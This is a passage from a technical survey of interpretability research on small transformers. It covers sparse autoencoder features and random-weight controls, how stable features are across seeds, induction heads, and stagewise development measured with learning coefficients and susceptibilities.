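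Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of a correct set of features. They assume that a model builds its vectors from a fixed stock of basic features, only a few of which are active at once. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, any smaller set of features that describes every vector exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many at a time. For example, a person who sees the same tree beside the same pavement every day could invent one word for both, but that word would make it awkward to describe a tree anywhere else, so separate words are more efficient.

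One theory predicts that the most common basic features appear in dictionaries first and remain as the dictionaries grow. In tests on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned when it grew further. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

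A broad feature and its narrower versions can exist together in a large dictionary, which appears to contradict Dorrell. Differences in how the methods enforce sparsity may explain some of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues limit the number of features that can be active at once, but do not penalise additional features below that limit. The autoencoders that Bricken and colleagues used penalise every active feature, which favours compound features such as "blue square".

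Peng and colleagues did not test a one-layer transformer, so the question is open for the model with 512 neurons. For now, any count of its features depends on the dictionary. The model has three features for base64 only in the dictionary with 4,096 features. It is safer to say that the model distinguishes base64 from other text and uses the difference in its predictions, because that holds at every dictionary size the researchers describe.

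### Features from children's stories

Nobody in this literature has analysed a one-layer model of a small corpus as thoroughly as Bricken and colleagues analysed their model of general text. The closest counterpart is Evan Anders's informal LessWrong study, *How polysemantic can one neuron be* (2024), which examined a two-layer, 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories. Anders used an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the MLP in the model's second layer. Its dictionary has 32,768 features, about 30 of which are active on a typical token.

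On a few sample stories, replacing the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss by about 25%, while removing the MLP raised it by 115%. The features therefore recovered roughly 78% of the MLP's contribution to lowering the loss. This is close to the 79% for the one-layer model of general text, although Anders's sample was much smaller.

To see how many features a single neuron can be involved in, Anders found the neuron with the largest coefficient in each feature's direction. Most neurons had the largest coefficient in only a handful of features, but neuron 703 had it in 475. A feature can be spread over many neurons, and its largest coefficient may be a small part of the total, so this doesn't mean that neuron 703 represents 475 things by itself.

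Anders read the ten strongest examples for about 150 of these features. The 100 or so features with the highest activations were easy to label, but neuron 703 contributed little to most of them. The 50 that pointed most strongly along the neuron were harder to interpret. This agrees with the results from the model of general text, where the clearest features did not correspond to single neurons.

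The labels reflect the corpus. Some features respond to parts of "Once upon a time", and others to "The moral of the story". Several respond to verbs ending in "-ing" or to objects in a fixed type of sentence. A number seem to concern happiness or excitement and make an exclamation mark more likely. These come closest to an abstract category. Bricken and colleagues did not find features of this kind in general text, possibly because children's stories mention feelings so often. But an excitement feature could also be responding to a few common words such as "happy" and "wow", and Anders did not test it on an exciting scene without such words.

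The study has no ablations of single features and no second seed, and one person wrote all the labels from the examples that activated each feature most strongly. Such examples can prove little, as a bug in Anders's code showed. For a while, the bug fed the autoencoder activations from the model's first layer, although the autoencoder had learned its features from the second. Some features still looked interpretable because, for instance, all their top examples were on line breaks in similar contexts. Anders wondered whether the two layers store some features in the same directions. Another possibility is that almost any direction will pick out a few similar tokens, and a reader will find a pattern in them.

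## What the same methods find in untrained networks

A feature can look interpretable because of the text alone. An untrained one-layer transformer with random weights still gives "pond" the same vector every time the word occurs. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features, could therefore produce a feature for "pond" with a tidy list of example sentences, although the network has learned nothing.

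In a well-known 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems. Its demonstration applied a simple probe to the activations of BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomized. The probe still distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. One likely reason is that reviews containing "awful" and reviews containing "wonderful" produce different activations in any network.

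### Shuffling the weights of a one-layer model

As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model of general text, then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled network's activations. Shuffling changes only the order of the numbers in each matrix, so the two networks don't differ in the size of their weights.

Many of the resulting features respond to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others respond to seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognisable kind of text, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens in the text does.

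By this standard, the Arabic-script feature is evidence of learning, but a feature for "span" is not. The blind scores in the previous section can't show whether features result from learning, because they compare features with neurons from the same trained network.

### Larger networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried the same idea on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

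| Version | Token vectors | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Partly random | trained | random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Fully random | random, with the mean and variance of the trained vectors | random, as above |
| Untrained | starting values | starting values |
| Noise control | a new random vector each time a token occurs | trained |

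The researchers trained autoencoders on the residual stream at several layers and picked 100 features at random from each. Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, wrote a description of each feature from examples that activated it. It then received texts with some tokens marked and had to judge, using only its description, whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a text where they did above one where they did not, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

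In the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only the noise control scored near chance, even though its weights are trained, because its tokens have no consistent vectors for a feature to detect. A network with random weights does have consistent token vectors, and these appear to be enough for a high score.

The published examples from that model show what the random versions contain:

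| Version | Text that activates the feature | Llama's description, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | "Economic Development Authority", "Economic Development Corporation" | economic concepts, development and business |
| Untrained | tennis trainers, medical "task trainers", Asics trainers | people who train others, units of measurement, abbreviations |
| Partly random | "latimes", "superlativeness", "Dovlatov" | nouns or adjectives in various contexts |
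| Fully random | "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions", "Tony Stark" | people or entities with authority over something |

The "trainers" feature covers coaches, medical equipment and shoes, so it tracks a token rather than an idea. Llama's description of the "Stark" feature sounds like an abstract category, but the examples share only the letters "Stark". The feature from the trained network differs less from these two than its description suggests, because the token "Development" activates it in all three published examples.

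A short calculation shows how random layers can preserve structure. Suppose a token's vector x is a sum of a few features from a large set, so that x = D z, where the columns of D are the features' directions and z is a list of strengths that are mostly zero. A random matrix W turns this into:

W x = (W D) z

A linear map changes the directions of the features but not which few are active or how strongly, so an autoencoder can look for them again. An MLP is non-linear, so this argument no longer holds exactly. But when Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word vectors through random MLPs, the output was sometimes easier to describe with a few features than the input. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve this structure or create it.

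### Counting the tokens behind a feature

Heap and colleagues expected trained networks to have more abstract features than random ones, so they also measured how many different tokens activate each feature. For the examples that activate a feature most strongly, let p(t) be the share of its total activation that falls on token t. The token entropy is:

H = − sum over tokens t of p(t) × log₂ p(t)

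With invented features, the measure works like this:

| Tokens that activate the feature | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Stark | 1 | 0 |
| hungry, starving | ¾, ¼ | 0.81 |
| hungry, starving, tummy, rumbled | ¼ each | 2 |

Features from the random networks tended to have low entropy, and their entropy did not increase in later layers. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. Features from the noise control had high entropy in every layer because they respond to an arbitrary mixture of tokens.

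Entropy is most useful together with the description score. In the random versions of the largest model, features that responded to more tokens were usually harder to describe. The trained version also had features with both high entropy and high scores, meaning that one description covered the many different tokens they responded to. The average score doesn't show this difference, which is the main reason Heap and colleagues recommend against relying on it.

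They also say that entropy is not a direct measure of abstraction. A base64 feature could have high entropy because base64 contains many tokens, but it would still represent a file format. Conversely, the feature for "the" in physics texts would have low entropy, although it depends on context. Low entropy is also common in trained models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much of a feature's activation comes from its top 30 tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, those tokens accounted for more than half of the activation in 30% to 78% of the top-ranked features.

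### Is the one-layer result still good evidence?

The two studies' findings differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that random networks yield mainly token-specific features, but they differ on whether automated scores reveal this. Heap and colleagues report that random versions of the smaller Pythia models had relatively low scores, and that the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as models grew. They regard this as consistent with the earlier one-layer result, where automated scores did separate trained from random networks. The difference is one of degree, since they also describe the results for their smallest model as broadly similar across trained and random versions.

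Dictionary size might explain part of the trend. The autoencoders had 64 features for every dimension of the residual stream, or about 33,000 for the smallest Pythia model and 262,000 for the largest. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionary could have a separate feature for each token. However, changing the dictionary size in a 160-million-parameter model made little difference to the scores, so dictionary size can't be the whole explanation.

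The choice of activations may matter too. The residual stream carries each token's own vector through every layer, which makes single-token features easy to find. Bricken's team analysed the MLP's neurons instead. Nobody has run the experiment on both kinds of activations in the same one-layer model, so the one-layer result still holds. But it comes from only one network and one method of shuffling.

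### An autoencoder with random parts

In Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the language model keeps its trained weights and the autoencoder gets random ones. The researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds:

- a frozen decoder, in which the features' directions stay at their random starting values;
- a frozen encoder, whose weights stay random, so that training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder;
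- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

On layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, the restricted autoencoders came close to ordinary ones on several standard tests. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, on how well a language model could describe their features, and 0.69 against 0.72 on how well a single feature could identify a property such as the language of a text. On a third test, which edited one fact without changing related ones (for example, moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French), they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

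The soft-frozen decoder is a weak control because it can still learn a lot: a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still reach 0.6 with an unrelated direction. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests. In one comparison, an ordinary autoencoder explained 85% of the variation in the activations, the soft-frozen version explained 79%, and the two fully frozen versions explained only about 60%.

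Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in these activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

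These experiments show that an autoencoder can score well without finding the units the language model uses. The model's weights were trained in every case, so the results are not evidence that it lacks concepts.

### Different runs, different features

If an autoencoder finds the model's own units, a second run on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the autoencoder's random seed. They paired the features from two runs to maximize total similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two features' encoder directions and between their decoder directions.

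The two runs shared only 30% of about 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42% of about 33,000 features for a smaller Pythia model. Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run was unrelated. A feature with a good description therefore won't necessarily appear in another run.

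Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Features that almost never reappeared mostly tracked spelling, punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the automatic descriptions of these features, against 11% for features that nearly always reappeared. Removing unstable features also harmed predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity.

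Sets of unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of the activation space, so the features were not pure noise. A model may therefore represent something reliably even if no single feature for it is stable.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an exception to the rule that unstable features matter little. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second run. This happened because a few extremely large activation values put most of the variation along a single direction, which was represented by a different set of features in each run. When they handled that direction separately, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features in the affected models had a match in a second run. Across whole dictionaries, the share stayed between 44% and 68%.

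The sparsity penalty used on the one-layer model is among the more stable methods. Paulo and Belrose found better agreement with such a penalty than with a fixed limit on how many features can be active, and so did Delisle and Tan. The agreement between the two one-layer transformers can't be compared with these percentages, because Bricken's team matched features by their activity rather than their directions.

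### Single-token features in trained models

Single-token features appear even in random networks. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts them in six trained models. Under its strict definition, a feature is single-token if its second-highest activation is at least 30% lower than its highest, at least 60% of its top 20 activations fall on one word and its variants, and the token begins a word.

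In GPT-2 small, 364 features met this definition, and 331 of them (91%) were in the first layer. But those 331 are only 1.35% of that layer's 24,576 features. A looser definition gives 7,171 features, which the paper reports as 29.2%, but that percentage divides a count from all twelve layers by the number of features in one layer. The 7,171 features are about 2.4% of all the features in the model.

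The low share doesn't mean the rest of the first layer is abstract. Cho and colleagues describe this layer as encoding tokens before attention moves information between positions. If so, its features can depend only on the current token and its position, and many of the other 98.65% must respond to small groups of tokens. The definition also excludes most word fragments. Without the condition about the beginning of a word, the count rises from 364 to 4,227.

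Single-token features also affect predictions. Across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, removing these features lowered the logit of the feature's own token significantly more than removing comparable features did in 178 of 208 layers.

### Do features describe the model or the data?

An autoencoder learns from a network's activations, which reflect both the text and what the network does with it. Bricken and colleagues accept that an interesting feature could in principle be only a pattern in the text that remains after the first part of the network. They argue that a match between a feature's activity and its effect on predictions must come from the model, because the autoencoder never receives those predictions.

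A network with random weights predicts text very badly, so its features have no sensible effect on the text it predicts. This is a strong reply to the random-weight results. Heap and colleagues say that the usual measure of how well an autoencoder preserves predictions is meaningful only for the trained network. They argue that average description scores don't prove that autoencoders find more in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more there.

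The reply establishes less than it may seem. For the Arabic-script feature, such a match shows that the model uses some information about the script. It doesn't show that this feature is the unit the model uses, since autoencoders with random parts also did well at editing facts. It also doesn't show that the information is abstract, since single-token features affect predictions too. The contrast between model and data is also too sharp, because training stores patterns from the data in the weights. For example, a table of which word follows which describes the corpus and a model that has learned the table equally well.

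### What a claim about a small model should report

Suppose a researcher reports a feature for hunger in a one-layer model of children's stories. Three kinds of evidence would address the problems above:

| Evidence | How to get it | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random control | train the same autoencoder on copies of the model with shuffled weights | the copies yield features that are just as broad and as easy to describe |
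| Causal test | remove and strengthen the feature, and do the same with random directions of equal size | words such as "eat" and "food" change no more than they do for a random direction |
| Measure of abstraction | compute token entropy, then try sentences with new wording | the feature is active on "hungry" but not on "her tummy rumbled" |

Each kind covers cases that the others miss. For example, an arbitrary mixture of tokens could have high entropy, but it should have no consistent effect on words about food.

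*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting how much the result varies between seeds and comparing it with several random networks. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Running this many takes little compute for a one-layer model. The paper also suggests using partly trained networks as controls. These would be especially informative for models trained on children's stories, because a model learns simple word statistics early in training. If its hunger feature is as good then as at the end of training, the feature probably reflects those statistics and nothing more abstract.

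## What a second attention layer adds

A one-layer transformer can learn to continue "R" with "alph" when "Ralph" has appeared earlier, but it needs a separate link for each name. With a second attention layer, a model can instead use one general rule: find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. An attention head that applies this rule is called an induction head. Unlike a class of similar tokens, the rule also generalises to pairs of tokens that never occurred together in the corpus.

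### One phrase through two layers

In the first section's example, the right continuation of "red ball, blue cup, red" is "ball". Here we leave out the commas to keep the example short, and put a start marker at the front.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about the earlier token into the residual stream. In "red ball", the vector at "ball" then contains information about both tokens.

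In the second layer, the induction head at the final "red" computes a query that matches any position marked as coming after "red". The best match is therefore "ball", not the earlier "red". With invented scores:

| Token | Mark from the first layer | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | none | 3 | 5% |
| red | after the start marker | 0 | under 1% |
| ball | after "red" | 6 | 94% |
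| blue | after "ball" | 0 | under 1% |
| cup | after "blue" | 0 | under 1% |
| red | after "cup" | 0 | under 1% |

The head's OV circuit copies the attended token, which raises the logit of "ball". If the last token had been "green", no mark would have matched, and the start marker would have received 80% of the attention. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads attend to the start marker when nothing matches. Attending to it adds almost nothing to the prediction.

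The attention score can be written in the notation of the one-layer tables. Let O₁ and V₁ be the first-layer head's matrices, and Q and K the second-layer head's. If the first-layer head attends only to the previous token, the part of the score that produces induction is:

score of j, seen from i = tᵢᵀ (Eᵀ Qᵀ K O₁ V₁ E) tⱼ₋₁

The product in brackets is a table with a row and a column for every token, like the QK table of a one-layer head, but each column corresponds to the token before position j, not the token at j. If the largest entries are on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

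This arrangement is called K-composition because the first head changes the second head's keys. A first-layer head can also change a later head's queries (Q-composition) or the information the later head moves (V-composition).

### Three checks and a correction

Elhage and colleagues first noticed induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model when they looked at its attention on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into pieces, and several second-layer heads attended from one piece to the token that had followed it earlier. Because one paragraph is weak evidence, the researchers also gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, even though ordinary word statistics are useless on such a sequence.

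Their third check used the weights. As with copying heads, a table with mostly positive eigenvalues suggests that tokens are linked to themselves. An induction head needs two such tables, one that matches a token with its earlier copy and one that copies the attended token. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. The researchers considered whether this was circular, since they had selected the heads for strong K-composition, but strong composition could just as easily have produced negative eigenvalues.

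They also used ablation to check whether they had overlooked V-composition, which lets two heads act together as one "virtual" head. Removing the contribution of all such pairs had little effect on the loss. Most heads seemed to take part in no composition, and the researchers described these as a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

Part of that description was wrong because of a software bug, which the team later reported in a correction. To measure composition, they multiplied the matrices of two heads and calculated the size of the product. Their code reordered the matrices to save time, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but changes the size. The faulty measure happened to respond strongly to the link between a previous-token head and an induction head and to filter out most other composition.

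Because of a bug, the original diagram showed the induction heads depending on a single first-layer head. In the corrected version, two of them also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens, which would allow them to match more than one preceding token. The bug affected only this diagram, and the link to the previous-token head is as strong as before. Still, the team published too simple an account of a two-layer model even though they had access to all its weights.

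### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the same heads in 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They could not work out the circuits of large models from the weights, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise the logit of that following token.

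Induction behaviour alone does not reveal which circuit produces it. Researchers saw signs in GPT-2 of a second mechanism, based on Q-composition, in which an earlier head finds a previous copy of the current token and records its position. The induction head then attends to the position after that copy.

Olsson and colleagues studied how much these heads contribute to in-context learning, which they define as predicting better later in a text than near the beginning. They measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, a model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token. Induction heads formed during the same period. The ordinary one-layer models never formed them and gained little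 in-context learning.

Predictions changed as one would expect from heads that copy. After the change, models were better at completing "The Dursleys" because the name had occurred before. They were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other, for example if the model learns to combine layers in several useful ways at once. Ablation is better evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared when the researchers removed the induction heads. They considered the same experiment only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and did not run it on the largest models.

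*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance. The largest model did much worse but stayed above chance, so it probably also had another method. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

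Some heads in the 40-layer model did more than copy. One attended to the corresponding word in an earlier sentence when the same statement appeared in English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colons, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, which made up roughly a quarter of the text. Both heads also met the definition of an induction head when tested on random tokens.

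Treating "June" and "March" alike requires grouping words by meaning. But these heads receive vectors that earlier layers have already processed, and the researchers suggest that those layers may do this grouping. An induction head in a two-layer attention-only model has only one layer of heads before it, so it's unlikely to match words by meaning in the same way.

### How large would one layer have to be?

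To prove the first section's lower bound on the size of a one-layer transformer, Sanford and colleagues imagined two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them without telling her which.

They build an input for the transformer by alternating Bob's symbols with Alice's bits. Bob writes a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before every other bit, and the sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0 and 1 and Bob wants the second, the input is:

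0 **1** ? **0** 0 **1** ?

Alice's bits are in bold. The bit Bob wants comes right after the earlier question mark, so a transformer that does the induction task outputs that bit.

In a one-layer transformer, a head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all the tokens. Each key depends only on a token and its position, and Alice and Bob both know that the query comes from a question mark. Alice can therefore calculate the weighted average over her tokens and their total weight, and send these few numbers to Bob. He combines them with the contribution of his own tokens to get the head's output.

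Alice doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so her message has to contain enough information for all of them, or at least k bits. With h heads, vectors of length m and p bits of precision, her message has C × h × m × p bits, where C is a constant. An input of n tokens contains (n − 1)/2 of Alice's bits, so:

h × m × p ≥ (n − 1) / 2C

Doubling the input length doubles the minimum size of a one-layer transformer, but a two-layer transformer needs only one head in each layer, whatever the length. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), similar arguments show that a one-layer transformer of fixed size can't recognise correctly nested brackets of every length, a task related to the bracket matching that two-layer models learned.

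The theorem doesn't explain why one-layer models fail to learn induction on inputs of ordinary length. For 1,024 tokens, the formula requires the product of the number of heads, the vector length and the bits per number to be at least 511 / C, which is less than 511 because C is greater than 1. A model with 8 heads, vectors of length 256 and 16-bit numbers has a product of 32,768, far above this minimum, so the theorem doesn't show that the model is unable to do the task.

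An experiment by Olsson and colleagues gives a more practical explanation. They changed the attention heads so that each key is a mixture of the keys for two neighbouring tokens:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models gained in-context learning, and deeper models gained it earlier in training. An ordinary one-layer model therefore falls short because its keys lack information about the previous token, which a second layer can provide. Sanford and colleagues' proof does not cover the changed model, because the keys at Alice's positions would depend on Bob's symbols.

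### Five stages of training

Several papers follow one small model through training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model with 8 heads per layer, 3.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. They trained it on a subset of the Pile, the general text collection that Bricken and colleagues also used, for 50,000 steps of about 100,000 tokens each.

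To divide training into stages, the researchers estimated a quantity called the local learning coefficient. They made many small random changes to the weights, favouring changes that kept the loss low, and measured how much the loss rose:

coefficient = constant × (average loss after the changes − loss before them)

A low value means that many changes to the weights barely affect the predictions, so in this sense the model is simple. The researchers placed a boundary between stages wherever the coefficient briefly stopped rising or falling. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and attention heads:

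| Stage | Steps | Tokens processed by the end | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | 92 million | learned which token tends to follow which |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | 670 million | began to use position and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | 870 million | previous-token heads began to form |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | 1.7 billion | induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
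| 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | 5.1 billion | no major change found |

In the first stage, the model got better at predicting pairs such as "strugg" followed by "le". In the second, it learned longer sequences such as the pieces of "Linux" and "Python". In the third and fourth, it got better at completing "Dursley" once the name had appeared earlier in the text. This order fits Im and colleagues' proof that a transformer first learns which token follows which.

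Measuring composition revealed the new circuit during the second stage, before the attention patterns or predictions showed any sign of induction. The heads that would become the previous-token and induction heads had already begun to work together. The learning coefficient fell during the third stage, so the model became simpler by this measure, although the researchers could not say why.

At step 900, a one-layer version of the model had learned the word-pair statistics and was starting to use position and learn longer sequences, just like the larger model. The second layer therefore made its main difference later.

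The first four stages appeared in all five training runs, which used different seeds, but the fifth stage split into two in three of the runs. Placing the boundaries between stages requires choices, such as how much to smooth the curve. Changes in the coefficient coincided with changes in the model, but Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other.

This small model was trained on a large corpus. By the end of the first stage, it had processed about 92 million tokens, close to the BabyLM challenge's upper limit of 100 million words, though many of these tokens are only parts of words. The induction circuit was complete only after about 1.7 billion tokens. We can't tell from these runs whether a model would also form the circuit by going through a smaller corpus many times.

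### Which heads help with which tokens

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same model in *Structural Inference* to test a way of finding structure without first guessing what each head does. Their measure, susceptibility, is based on small random changes to the weights of one head.

Each change affects the model's average loss over the corpus and its loss on any particular token. Suppose the head is an induction head and the token is "urs" in a repeated "Dursley". Changes that damage the head should make predictions worse on average and make this token especially hard to predict, in which case the head "expresses" the token. For the first "Mrs Potter", the same damage should improve the prediction, because the head wrongly raises the probability of "Dursley". The head then "suppresses" the token.

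With L for the average loss, L* for its value before the change, and ℓ for the loss on the token in question, the definition is:

susceptibility = − covariance of (L − L*) and (ℓ − L)

Covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Here are four changes to an induction head, with invented numbers:

| Change to the head | L − L* | ℓ − L for the repeated "urs" | ℓ − L for the first "Potter" |
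|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages. For "urs" this is 15 − 2.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the susceptibility is −2.5, and a negative value indicates expression. For "Potter" it is 10 − 2.5 × 5 = −2.5, so the susceptibility is +2.5, which indicates suppression. (In practice, the researchers compare each value with the head's average before interpreting its sign.)

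The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how a material responds to a magnetic field. Here, a small change in the corpus plays the role of the field. The head's susceptibility describes how its contribution to the loss would respond if, for example, a certain continuation became slightly more common.

Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of their text collections, including code, patents and legal opinions. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation. They did this separately for each layer:

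| Component | Share of variation, first layer | Share of variation, second layer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 99.1% | starts of words versus ends of words |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.4% | induction |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.1% | closing brackets |

The first component involves all the heads about equally. They tend to express spaces and the starts of words, and to suppress word endings, repeated pairs and closing brackets. Baker and colleagues connect this to the problem of dividing a stream of language into words, which infants also have to solve. The model's version is much easier, because a token that starts a word usually includes the space before it.

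The second component is the best evidence for the method. It separates two previous-token heads, two induction heads and one head that attends to the current token from the other eleven heads. Earlier research had identified the same five as the induction circuit, but the new analysis found them without using that information. It also recovered the corresponding heads in three more training runs. The third component is less clear. Ablation had linked three of its five heads to closing brackets.

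It is less certain that susceptibility measures whether a head helps with a particular token. Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change in its loss when they removed the head. They take this as a sign that susceptibility provides new information, but it also means removing the head doesn't confirm the labels "expression" and "suppression" for individual tokens. Changing a head slightly is a different experiment from removing it, and the results of slight changes depend on sampling settings whose effects are still poorly understood.

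### Eight patterns on a map

Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, turned these into a map of 260,000 tokens, on which tokens are close together if the heads affect their predictions in similar ways. They coloured the map according to eight patterns:

| Pattern | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
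| Word start | letters with a space before them | " The" |
| Word part | letters that do not end a word | "urs" in "Dursley" |
| Word end | letters that end a word | "ley" in "Dursley" |
| Numeric | digits | 2024 |
| Spacing | spaces, tabs and line breaks | a line break |
| Delimiter | brackets | a closing bracket |
| Formatting | punctuation and other layout symbols | a full stop |
| Induction | the second token of an uncommon pair that has already occurred | "kite" in "red kite … red kite" |

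At the end of training, the points form a long, thin shape with coloured stripes, which the researchers call the rainbow serpent. Tokens that most heads express are at one end, and tokens that most heads suppress are at the other. Repeated pairs are on one side of the shape and word endings on the other. Word starts, numbers, brackets and spacing tokens also have recognisable areas.

Most of the stripes appeared late. The colours had barely separated at step 900, and the serpent still looked scrambled at step 9,000. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the induction heads were forming, the serpent thickened as repeated pairs moved away from the other tokens.

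Wang and colleagues made the map with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together when reducing many dimensions to two or three. UMAP can distort larger distances and create false clusters, so they varied its main setting widely and discarded anything that did not appear every time. The separation of induction patterns also appears in principal component analysis, so it is not an artifact of UMAP.

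### An unexpected fin for spaces

The map also contained a group of spacing tokens that stuck out from the body like a fin, a structure nobody had reported in this model before. The tokens in the fin follow other spacing tokens, and those further out usually follow longer runs, some of them hundreds of tokens long.

Runs of spaces help with prediction because programmers indent code with them. The tokenizer makes them more prominent, since its small vocabulary leaves many spaces as separate tokens. In the code collection, spacing tokens are the most common of the eight patterns.

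Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to distinguish and count spacing tokens, possibly with many heads working together. The map is better evidence that the model distinguishes these tokens than that it counts them. A head that averages over the preceding text could detect that it is mostly spaces without keeping a count, much as the sparse model in Gao and colleagues' study estimated how deeply brackets were nested. The fin isn't visible in the first three principal components, so a simpler method could easily miss it. The researchers can explain how the induction circuit works, but they can't yet explain the fin.

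### The same layout with different heads

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more models, trained from different starting weights and with the training text in a different order. All four maps had a similar overall shape, with the patterns in similar places and a fin of spacing tokens.

The heads responsible were different in each model. Their numbers mean nothing by themselves, since swapping two heads in a layer would leave the predictions unchanged. It is more informative that the models did not all use the same number of heads:

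| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The fin also developed differently across the four seeds. With the first two, a group of spacing tokens separated from the body during training, and with the first it later rejoined. With the other two, no group separated. Wang and colleagues examined the first seed more closely than the rest and do not know what caused the difference.

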